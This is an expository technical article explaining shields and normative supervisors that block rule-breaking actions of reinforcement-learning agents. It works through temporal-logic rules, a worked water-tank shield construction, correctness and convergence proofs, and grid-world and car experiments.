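# Shields and normative supervisors for reinforcement-learning agents

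## What a shield is, and the ideas it is built from

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a component between a learning agent and its environment that prevents the agent from taking actions that would break a formally written rule. A normative supervisor does a similar job for norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions like those in law and ethics. Both exist because learning by trial and error doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow any rule.

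*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the running example of a drone delivering a parcel between buildings. The drone's controller proposes to fly one cell north on a grid map. The shield contains the rule "do not crash into a building" and a model of how the drone moves, including a southwest wind that sometimes pushes it a cell to the east. If the northward move could crash the drone into a building, the shield blocks it and the drone does something else. Otherwise, the shield lets the move through unchanged.

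### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) together with the next state. The rule by which it picks, often a neural network, is its policy. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

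$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. On the drone's map, the states are cells. Flying north from cell 4A leads to 4B with probability $p$, but with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes the drone into 5B, where there is a building.

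The agent usually does not know these probabilities and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a popular method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step, it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. But the agent gets no direct evidence about actions it has never tried, so it has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy strategy, it picks a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. A drone flying among buildings could crash while taking these random actions.

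### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

The natural first idea is to subtract points for hitting a wall. *FAITH* (2026), which presents a safety filter for high-dimensional systems, writes the penalised reward as

$$r_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\,[h(s)]_+$$

where $h(s)$ is positive when state $s$ violates the constraint, $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

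Penalizing crashes doesn't prevent them during training, because the agent receives the penalty only after it crashes. An agent with no other source of knowledge has to fly into walls, probably many times, to learn that doing so loses points.

Even after training, the agent weighs the penalty against other rewards. Suppose flying through a gap between two buildings saves the drone time worth 10 points but carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, which has a penalty of 500 points. The expected penalty is 5 points, so flying through the gap gives the highest expected reward. If the crash penalty were 2,000 points, the expected penalty would be 20 points, and the best policy would be to go round. The right $\beta$ depends on risks and rewards that the designer may not know. Even with the right $\beta$, the agent learns only an approximation of the best policy.

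A very large penalty does not solve the problem either. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on RL under constraints, a smooth penalty typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Certain nonsmooth penalties do so with a finite coefficient, under extra conditions. Large coefficients also add noise to the learning signal and can make the agent too cautious to do its task well.

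Penalties can teach an agent to behave safely. In one of the drone experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent restrained only by penalties eventually learned to avoid collisions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) also removes some of the guesswork in setting penalties by keeping a separate reward signal for each aim, such as one for the task and one for a norm. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used this separation to get the desired behaviour from a game-playing agent whatever the size of the penalty. But an agent that learns from penalties still has to misbehave before it can learn not to.

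### Rules about sequences of states

To block an action before it does harm, a shield needs the rule in a form a program can work with. Most of the shields discussed here use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) provides a useful example, the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. Let $h$ mean that the highway has a green light and $f$ that the farm road has one. Each light is otherwise red.

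- "Always", written G. $G\,\neg(h\wedge f)$: the two roads never have green together.
- "Next", written X. $G(h\rightarrow X\neg f)$: whenever the highway has green, the farm road does not have green one step later. The green light cannot jump from the highway to the farm road without a step in which both are red.
- "Eventually", written F. $F f$: at some point the farm road gets green.
- "Until", written U. $\neg f\;U\;\neg h$: the farm road stays red until the highway turns red, and the highway does turn red at some point.

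If both roads have green at step 40, the rule against double green is broken, and nothing the lights do later can fix that. The rule is therefore a safety property, meaning that every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The farm road eventually gets green" is a liveness property. No finite wait proves a violation, because green may still come at the next step. These categories don't always match everyday usage. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property, but adding a 30-minute deadline makes it a safety property, because a drone that misses the deadline can't undo the violation by arriving later.

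Shields mostly enforce safety properties because only a finite history is available at run time. A shield that enforced "eventually reach the goal" would have to take over at some point, but whatever point the designer chose, the agent might have reached the goal by itself shortly afterwards. A shield can still block moves that make the goal permanently unreachable, such as draining the battery halfway there. An agent that keeps trying every remaining action, as an ε-greedy one does, will then eventually reach the goal.

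An action may make a safety violation unavoidable long before the violation happens. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. If the car needs fifty metres to brake, intervening in the last metre is too late. The shield has to keep the car inside the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. Computing that region requires an abstraction, which is a finite, simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real environment that matters to the rule.

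### Norms, and what happens after a violation

This treatment works well for a rule like "do not crash", but not for much of law and morality. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and related notions, developed in response to the difficulties. Neufeld's TU Wien dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), sets out the basic vocabulary.

An obligation requires something, often under a condition, such as locking the door at night. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as drive through a red light. A permission allows something and cannot be violated. If you are allowed to enter a room, you do nothing wrong by staying outside. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition. Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms. Constitutive norms define one thing as counting as another. For example, driving at 65 kilometres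 an hour counts as speeding.

Neufeld's 2022 paper has a traffic rule that needs nearly all of this. You may not proceed at a red light, but you may turn right at one if it is safe. A human driver sees that the permission is an exception to the prohibition, but a program needs an added constitutive norm that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", perhaps through a further norm that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. Engineers could try to compile all this by hand into LTL formulas, but they might get the exceptions wrong.

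A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force only when another obligation has been violated. For example, you ought to keep your appointments, but if you miss one, you ought to apologise. The textbook example is Forrester's paradox, in which you ought not to murder, but if you do, you ought to murder gently. Contrary-to-duty obligations show the clearest difference between norms and safety properties. Once a bad prefix has occurred, a safety property is permanently violated and provides no guidance on what to do next, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation starts to apply at that point.

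Shields and normative supervisors differ when every available action breaks some norm. If no safe action exists, it is impossible to compute a shield, and the practical remedy is to relax the rule. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) presents a module designed to handle such situations. It uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules and exceptions can override a conclusion. When no action complies, the module chooses the one that scores as the lesser evil.

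### Before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from at each step. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces the choice if it risks breaking the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues described both arrangements, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

A pre-shield in effect gives the agent a different environment, one in which the unsafe actions do not exist. The learning algorithm must therefore handle a list of actions that changes from step to step. Several common algorithms have "masked" versions that do this, so pre-shielding is easy to use with them but awkward with other algorithms.

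A post-shield needs no such change, and it works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. Assigning rewards during training is awkward, though, because the shield may replace the action the agent chose. If the agent chose north and the shield sent the drone east, the reward goes to east, the action the drone carried out. For the rejected choice, north, Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing it or giving it the same reward as east. Either way, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

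The 2021 normative supervisor sits where a pre-shield would. It receives the agent's state and possible actions, removes the actions that break a norm, and passes the rest to a policy that is already trained.

### Where the idea comes from

All these components descend from supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham (1987) set out in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* for systems such as factories, where things happen as separate events. A supervisor can disable some events but not others. For example, it can stop a machine from starting but not from breaking down. Disabling everything would often satisfy the specification trivially, so they looked for the supervisor that allows as much behaviour as the specification permits, and proved that a unique best one exists. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall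 that an anonymous reviewer said finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the paper was not accepted until it reached a third journal.

The word "shield" comes from Bloem and colleagues, who were working on hardware in 2015. A modern circuit design can be too complex to prove correct, but a few of its critical properties may be simple, like those for the traffic lights. They proposed attaching a small component to the design's output that corrects errors only when necessary and as little as possible. The component could not halt the design or wait to see what came next, because a traffic light has to show something at every moment.

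Bloem and Bettina Könighofer then worked with researchers in Texas and Bremen to apply shields to learning agents. Their preprint with Alshiekh appeared in 2017, and the conference version at AAAI in 2018. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead credits a 2017 journal article by Könighofer and others with the first shields for RL. Normative supervisors followed in 2021 and remain a less common approach. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that most work on ethical RL agents changes the reward function or the policy itself.

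Shielding has not become routine. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise in formal methods and the work of building a model that shielding requires, and offers an extended version of the shield-building tool Tempest as a partial remedy.

### Three questions to put to any such component

Shields differ in what they guarantee. Some rule out violations whatever the environment does. Others only keep the probability of a violation below a threshold over a limited number of steps. A supervisor that falls back on the lesser evil will sometimes allow violations.

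A shield's guarantee holds only where its model of the environment is correct. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a crane as an obstacle. A normative supervisor needs only a labelling function, which lists the facts that are true in the current state. Without a model of where actions lead, however, it has little basis for making an agent brake well before it reaches a cliff.

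Blocking actions can speed up learning, because the agent spends no time on disastrous actions, or slow it down, because the agent never sees parts of the environment it could have learned from. A strict rule may also force the agent to take a longer route. The amount of computation is another problem, as it has been since supervisory control. A model of ten machines with five states each already has about ten million states.

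## The water tank: building a shield from temporal-logic rules

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a hot-water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows beforehand how. The agent controls the inlet valve and has to learn when to open and close it to save energy. While it learns, the shield has to stop it from flooding the tank, emptying it or wearing out the valve.

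The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Either way, between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent chooses "open" or "close" once a second.

The shield needs no information about energy because no safety rule involves it, so the shield can be small even when the learning problem is large.

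### From formula to automaton

In linear temporal logic the rule has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level}<100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The two parts of the top line keep the tank from running dry and from overflowing. Under the middle line, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, which makes three seconds in all. The bottom line is the same rule for opening.

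To apply the formula second by second, a program translates it into a safety automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states $Q$, a start state, a transition function $\delta$ and a set $F\subseteq Q$ of safe states. At every step it reads the latest observation and action and moves to the state given by $\delta$. A sequence of events satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton never leaves $F$.

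The tank's automaton only has to track how long the valve has been open or closed, up to three seconds. That takes six states (open for one, two, or at least three seconds, and the same for closed) plus an error state. If the valve has been open for one second, "open" leads to the state for two seconds open, and "close" leads to the error state.

The automaton receives one of three labels instead of the exact water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, or above 99 litres. The first and last labels both send it to the error state, so it is slightly stricter than the formula, which allows a level of half a litre.

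For long formulas, the translation can be the slowest step. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* that computing a controller from an arbitrary LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length. They use GR(1), a restricted form in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the system. A controller for a GR(1) formula can be computed in polynomial time. The tank is small enough that the difference doesn't matter, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed its shield in less than a second.

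### A model of the water

The automaton for the rule contains nothing about how water behaves, so it can't show that closing the valve now will empty the tank in three seconds. A second automaton, called the abstraction, provides that information. The tank's abstraction has 100 ordinary states, one for each litre-wide band of water level. Band 3, for example, covers levels from 3 up to 4 litres.

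With the valve open, the net flow is between 0 and 2 litres a second, so the level stays in its band or rises by one or two bands. With the valve closed, the level stays in its band or falls by one. Any other movement sends the abstraction to a separate error state. The abstraction contains no probabilities.

The exact definition uses an observer function $f$, which assigns a label to every state of the real environment. An automaton is an abstraction of a Markov decision process if it stays in its safe states on every sequence of labels and actions that the process can produce. The abstraction must therefore allow everything that can happen in the environment, though it may also allow things that never happen. If the real outflow never exceeded half a litre a second, the tank's abstraction would still be valid, but more pessimistic than necessary.

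If the designers' assumptions about the tank are too pessimistic, no shield can exist. Suppose they had allowed for an outflow of up to 2 litres a second. The inflow with the valve open might be only 1 litre a second, so the level could keep falling and the tank could run dry from any starting level, whatever the agent did. A shield exists in the actual example because the smallest inflow with the valve open equals the largest outflow.

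### The game and its 602 states

The next step combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. A state of the game is a pair $(q,q_{\mathcal M})$, where $q$ is the current state of the rule's automaton and $q_{\mathcal M}$ that of the abstraction. The environment player picks the next label, the agent player picks an action, and both automata move. The agent wins if the play stays forever within the safe set

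$$F^{g}=(F\times Q_{\mathcal M})\;\cup\;\big(Q\times(Q_{\mathcal M}\setminus F_{\mathcal M})\big)$$

where $F_{\mathcal M}$ is the set of safe states of the abstraction. A pair is in this set if the rule is still intact, or if the abstraction has failed.

States where the model of the water turns out to be wrong count as wins for the agent. If they counted as losses, the environment player could win from anywhere by making an impossible move, such as a drop from 50 litres to nothing in one second. No state would be winning for the agent, and there would be no shield. Counting these states as wins restricts the agent's task to the environments that the abstraction describes.

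Six valve states and 100 level bands give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues use one error state for all cases in which the rule is broken and one "paradise state" for all cases in which the abstraction has failed, bringing the total to 602 states.

### Working backwards from failure

The remaining step is to find the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard method, which computes the losing states first. It starts with the set of unsafe states. It then adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

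For the tank, this can be done by hand. The first round adds 18 pairs:

- All twelve pairs in band 0 or band 99, because the level may stay where it is for a second and produce a forbidden label.
- The four pairs in band 97 or 98 where the valve has been open for only one or two seconds. It has to stay open, and another 2 litres take the level to 99 or more.
- The two pairs in band 1 where the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds. It has to stay closed, and the level may fall below 1.

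The second round adds three pairs that can each lead to one of those 18: valve open for one second in band 95, valve open for one second in band 96, and valve closed for one second in band 2. The third round adds none, so 21 of the 600 pairs are losing and 579 are winning. This agrees with Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most states of the game are winning but a few are not.

| Valve setting so far | Winning levels (litres) | Actions the shield allows there |
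|---|---|---|
| Closed, 3 s or more | 1 to 99 | close from 2 upwards; open below 93 |
| Open, 1 s | 1 to 95 | open |
| Open, 2 s | 1 to 97 | open |
| Open, 3 s or more | 1 to 99 | open below 97; close from 4 upwards |
| Closed, 1 s | 3 to 99 | close |
| Closed, 2 s | 2 to 99 | close |

### Reading off the allowed actions

Once $W$ is known, the shield is little more than a lookup table. In game state $g$, with label $l$, the pre-shield's output is the list of all actions that keep the game in the winning region:

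$$\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)=\{a\in\mathcal A \mid \delta(g,l,a)\in W\}$$

The post-shield receives the agent's choice $a$ as well, and its output is a single action:

$$\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,l,a)=\begin{cases}a, & a\in\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)\\ a', & a\notin\lambda_{\text{pre}}(g,l)\end{cases}$$

Here $a'$ is an action chosen arbitrarily in advance from the pre-shield's list. The valve has only two positions, so the replacement can only be the other one. When there are more actions, the agent can submit a ranking instead of a single choice, and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe action.

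The tank's automata pair each action with the level that results from it. The agent doesn't know that level when it chooses, so the condition must hold for every next level the abstraction allows. The table also shows why the agent may need to observe the shield's state as well as the water level. At 3 litres, "close" is the only permitted action if the valve closed a second ago, but it is forbidden if the valve has been open for a while.

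Alshiekh and colleagues report that their shield blocks opening the valve when the water level is above 93, and that when the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, which adds 6 litres. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, the highest the automaton accepts, and from any higher level it can exceed that limit. The formula itself only requires a level below 100, which would allow the agent to open the valve at any level below 94, but the automaton's coarse labels rule out opening it between 93 and 94.

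Once the agent closes the valve, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which no water flows in and up to 3 litres may flow out. From 4 litres the level can fall to 1, the lowest value the automaton accepts, but from 3.5 it can fall to 0.5, which has a forbidden label. At 1 litre the agent has to open the valve again. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water flows in as flows out.

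The designers put only 0, 100 and three seconds in the formula, and the backward computation produced the limits of 93 and 4.

### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. Correctness means that every sequence of events that the environment, the agent and the shield can jointly produce obeys the rule, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The argument runs as follows:

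1. The game starts in $W$. (If it doesn't, there is no shield to build.)
2. By the definition of a winning region, the agent has an action in every state of $W$ that keeps the game in $W$, whatever the environment does. The list of allowed actions is therefore never empty.
3. The shield lets only such actions through, so the game never leaves $W$, and $W$ lies inside the safe set $F^g$.
4. Within $F^g$, the rule can be broken only if the abstraction has failed. By the definition of an abstraction, the real environment never makes it fail. So the rule is never broken.

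The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how good it is, so the agent can be a neural network that has only just started training. The guarantee is also absolute in the sense that it doesn't depend on how likely the dangerous outcomes are. A tank that might overflow once in a million years is treated the same as one that overflows every week. Shields that allow a small risk need a model with probabilities.

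Besides being correct, the shield must interfere minimally, which means it blocks an action only if it has to. Without this second property, a device that ignored the agent and cycled the valve on a fixed safe schedule would meet the requirements, though it would be useless for saving energy.

The proof starts with an action that the shield has blocked and constructs an environment in which allowing it would have made a violation possible, whatever the agent did afterwards. This environment is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, and it picks each next step uniformly at random from those the abstraction permits. Since the shield blocked the action, the environment player must have a way to force a violation using only permitted steps. The rule is a safety property, so the violation comes after finitely many steps, and any finite series of permitted steps has positive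 probability in the constructed environment.

An agent tries to close the valve when the tank holds 3.5 litres. In one hypothetical tank, each second with the valve closed brings a loss of either a full litre or nothing, with equal probability. The chance of three losses in a row is one in eight, and the agent isn't allowed to reopen the valve in time to prevent them. The shield can't distinguish this tank from the real one, so it has to block the action.

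The real tank may drain more slowly than the abstraction allows. If its outlet pipe is so narrow that it never loses more than half a litre a second, closing at 3.5 litres is safe, but the shield still blocks it. The shield interferes minimally only in comparison with other shields that work for every environment matching the abstraction. To make it interfere less, a designer has to supply a tighter abstraction.

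This rests on a classical result, given in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), that every winnable safety game has exactly one most permissive winning strategy. That strategy depends only on the current state of the game, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

Georgescu and colleagues tested how much this freedom helps, using the example of a mine whose pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could then set off an explosion. Electricity prices vary, so choosing when to pump can save money. In the final evaluation, a learning agent behind a shield averaged a reward of about −765, compared with about −1,018 for a fixed controller computed from the rules. Both obeyed the rules in every evaluation episode. The shielded agent did better because it could choose among all the safe actions, while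 the fixed controller always made the same safe move.

### What the guarantee depends on

Both proofs assume that the abstraction is correct. Suppose a pipe bursts and the level falls by 10 litres in a second. The abstraction has no such transition, so by convention the game enters the paradise state and never leaves it. Every action there counts as winning, so the output function permits all of them. Taken literally, the definition switches the shield off as soon as the tank departs from the abstraction.

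Georgescu and colleagues tested a failure of this kind in the mine. The original specification included the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, which was true during training but not during evaluation. When both occurred, the two original rules required opposite actions, and a conventional shield let the agent's action through. Compliance was still possible, and meant keeping the pump off whenever there was methane and running it when the water was high without methane. The agent with this shield had complied in every training episode, but it complied in none of the evaluation episodes across ten training runs. An episode counted as a failure after a single lapse, so the agent was not necessarily breaking the rules constantly, though a single lapse with methane in the mine may be enough to cause an accident.

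They got a similar result in the video game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. When the rate doubled partway down, an agent whose shield had worked perfectly in training ran out of oxygen in every evaluation episode. Their own system, which monitors the assumptions and repairs the specification when one fails, complied in all evaluation episodes of both experiments.

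The shield also depends on accurate labels. The proofs take the observer function as given, but in a real tank a gauge must supply it. If the gauge reads 2 litres too high, then at a true level of 2.5 litres the shield receives 4.5 and lets the agent close the valve. The tank may then run dry before the three seconds are up. The abstraction would not reveal the fault, because a reading that is always 2 litres too high still rises and falls at plausible rates.

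Finally, the guarantee covers only the formula. An agent that kept the tank below 15 litres all day would satisfy all four parts of it but leave the household short of hot water. The designers can add a rule to prevent this, but the obvious rule is not a safety property.

### Why "eventually" is harder

Suppose the household wants the tank to be more than half full again and again, written $GF(\text{level}>50)$ in LTL. This is a liveness property, so no state violates it and the backward computation has no starting point. There is also no right moment for the shield to force the valve open, since the agent might have opened it a little later anyway.

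There is also no most permissive strategy here, so "interfere as little as possible" no longer determines a single shield. A strategy that leaves the tank low for at most ten minutes at a time can satisfy the rule, and so can one with a limit of twenty minutes, or any other number. In a safety game, we could safely combine such strategies by allowing at each moment whatever at least one of them allows. Here, the combined strategy would always let the agent wait another minute, so the tank could stay low forever, which violates the rule.

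The environment can also make the rule impossible to keep. If outflow matches inflow from now on, the tank never fills, even if the valve is always open. Georgescu and colleagues hit this problem when they added a rule that high water in the mine must always recede eventually. The environment could keep methane in the mine forever, and then the pump could never run. They had to assume that the methane clears again and again for at least two steps in a row. That assumption is a liveness property too, so no program can catch a violation at run time; it can only issue a warning after a long wait.

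*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes two ways of dealing with liveness. One is to block only dead ends, such as a drained battery, and leave the rest to the agent's exploration. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues also block dead ends, which keeps the goal achievable from every state the agent visits, but they don't make the agent pursue it. In the water tank example, an agent that opened the valve only when forced to could keep the water level near the bottom indefinitely, even though the goal was always achievable.

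The review's other suggestion is to penalise both violating the property and interfering. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes shields of this kind for controllers such as those that run traffic lights. In the simplest version, the shield receives a penalty of 1 each time it changes an action and 0 otherwise. A separate penalty measures performance, for example total waiting time. Given both penalties and a probabilistic model, deciding when to interfere becomes an ordinary optimisation problem. But the answer depends on the chosen penalties, so the designer must again set weights, as with penalties in the reward function.

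More recently, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built a post-shield that does enforce liveness, by making the neglected action gradually more likely. It works on policies that assign each action a probability and choose at random. It uses the game to compute which actions are unsafe, which the agent may take only finitely often, and which it must keep taking if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. An unsafe action gets probability zero. For actions that the agent must keep taking, a counter $n$ records how often the agent has passed up the opportunity, and the shield adds $\gamma n$ to the action's probability $\mu(a)$ before rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If another action's probability falls to a threshold $\theta$ or below, the shield removes that action, so the agent cannot put off the neglected action forever.

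Suppose a policy opens the valve with probability 0.01 in a state where the goal requires opening it. With $\gamma=0.1$, the probability rises to $(0.01+0.5)/1.5$, or 34 per cent, after five missed opportunities. With $\theta=0.1$, the shield removes the option of closing after 89 misses, or after nine if $\gamma=1$.

Anand and colleagues prove that their shield satisfies the rule from anywhere in the winning region. They also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ make every history that could still lead to success almost as likely as it was without the shield. Both results can hold because a shield with a small $\gamma$ can delay most of its interference until after those steps. The user can adjust $\gamma$ while the system runs, for instance raising it when a robot's battery is low and the robot needs to reach the charger soon.

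## Grid worlds, a simulated car and an Atari game: how a shield changes learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on the water tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. In every setting, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and they usually learned faster. Later work has often found the same, but in some settings a shield slows the agent down or reduces its reward. The effect depends largely on how the learning algorithm handles the actions the shield blocks.

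### Learning from a list of allowed actions

An agent behind a pre-shield never takes a forbidden action, so it never has to assign a reward to one. Its learning algorithm still has to use the list of allowed actions twice, once to pick an action and once to update its estimates. In Q-learning, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

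where $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the shield allows in the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same change for deep Q-networks, in which a neural network supplies the estimates.

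The restriction on the maximum prevents an error. Suppose that running the water tank always uses energy, so every return is negative, and that all estimates start at zero. An action that the shield always blocks in some state keeps its estimate of zero, because the agent never tries it. An unrestricted maximum would pick that zero, and the agent would keep valuing the state as if running the tank from there used no energy.

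Other algorithms learn a policy that gives each action a probability. Masking sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the shield forbids the first, the agent picks the second 60 per cent of the time and the third 40 per cent.

### Which action gets the reward

With a post-shield, the agent still chooses forbidden actions, so the learning algorithm has to handle those choices. Suppose the tank's agent tries to close the valve at 3.5 litres, the shield keeps it open, and the system uses 2 units of energy in the next second. The agent updates its estimate for "open" with a reward of −2, as usual. It can update its estimate for "close" with either a punishment, say −10, or the same −2.

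If "close" gets the same reward as the action the shield replaces it with, the agent learns that both choices are equally good. That is true as long as the shield makes the replacement. Without the shield, the trained agent may close the valve and drain the tank.

Punishing the agent for trying to close the valve teaches it to avoid doing so, and the tank never has to run dry for it to learn this. But the agent learns this only in states where it has tried to close the valve, and it may not have tried often enough. With pre-shielding, the agent learns nothing about the actions it could never take, so a pre-shield also has to stay on after training.

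An agent that submits a ranked list of actions can learn about several of them from one step. If a robot in a grid world proposes north, then east, then west, and all three lead into walls, the shield moves it south. The robot can then update its estimates for all four directions.

Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods into four groups. Two credit the reward to the agent's own choice, one with a penalty for needing correction and one without. The other two credit the reward to the replacement, and one of them also penalises the agent's own choice. Krasowski and colleagues expect crediting the agent's own choice to suit on-policy algorithms, which learn from actions their current policy produced. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any recorded action, so they can use the replacement, which more accurately records what happened.

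### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge on an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, given enough exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that such proofs survive the addition of a shield. Their argument treats the shield as part of the environment. A state of the combined system is a pair $(s,g)$, where $s$ is the state of the original environment and $g$ that of the shield. With a pre-shield, the combined system is the original with some actions missing. With a post-shield, all actions remain, but some have different effects:

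$$\mathcal P'\big((s,g),a,(s',g')\big)=\mathcal P\big(s,\;\lambda_{\text{post}}(g,f(s),a),\;s'\big)$$

Here $g'$ is the shield's next state. Choosing $a$ has the effect that the shield's output would have had in the original environment. The combined system is a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one.

The argument holds only if the learner observes the shield's state. If the tank's agent could see only the water level, the same choice at the same level would have different effects for reasons the agent could not observe. The agent does not need to see the shield's state if the rule concerns only the current state, like "do not hit a wall", and the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction.

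The shield must also stay the same throughout learning. It may pick replacements at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. The argument doesn't cover such a method while the shield is still changing. It also doesn't provide a convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack one without a shield, which includes deep Q-networks in general.

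Convergence alone doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because the shield may have removed the best one. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for safety filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. These filters act as post-shields but work directly on a continuous environment instead of a finite abstraction. Their result assumes a perfect filter, one that overrides an action exactly when the action could take the agent out of the winning region. An agent that learns with such a filter and keeps it after training can get arbitrarily close to the return of the best safe policy.

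A perfect filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so every safe policy is still available to the agent. It makes every other policy safe, so the agent cannot gain by proposing unsafe actions. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return among safe policies.

This doesn't hold for a shield with a pessimistic abstraction, such as one that overestimates how fast the water tank drains. Such a shield blocks some safe actions, and if those would have saved energy, the agent can't learn to make those savings. The theorem also covers only the end of learning, so experiments are needed to find out whether the agent gets there faster or slower.

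### The first experiments

In the smaller of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, 9 cells by 9, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The larger world, 15 cells by 9, had an opponent circling the centre, which the robot also had to avoid. Computing the shields from exact models of the grids took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. The robot used Q-learning with a table of estimates.

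The experiment in the smaller grid compared a shielded robot that ranked three actions with two unshielded robots, one of which received a large penalty for unsafe actions. The shielded robot learned fastest. The heavily penalised robot was the only one that never reached the maximum reward, which fits the earlier point that large penalties can interfere with the task.

In the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. Robots that proposed a single action, or received penalties, settled on a worse path. All the robots were equally safe, so the difference came from the learning. Alshiekh and colleagues don't state how many training runs their curves are based on, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

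The simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A deep Q-network received the car's position and heading and chose among eight directions. The shield received only which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. That is enough warning, because a car heading straight for a wall needs 12 steps to turn parallel to it and gets only about 23 pixels closer while turning. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

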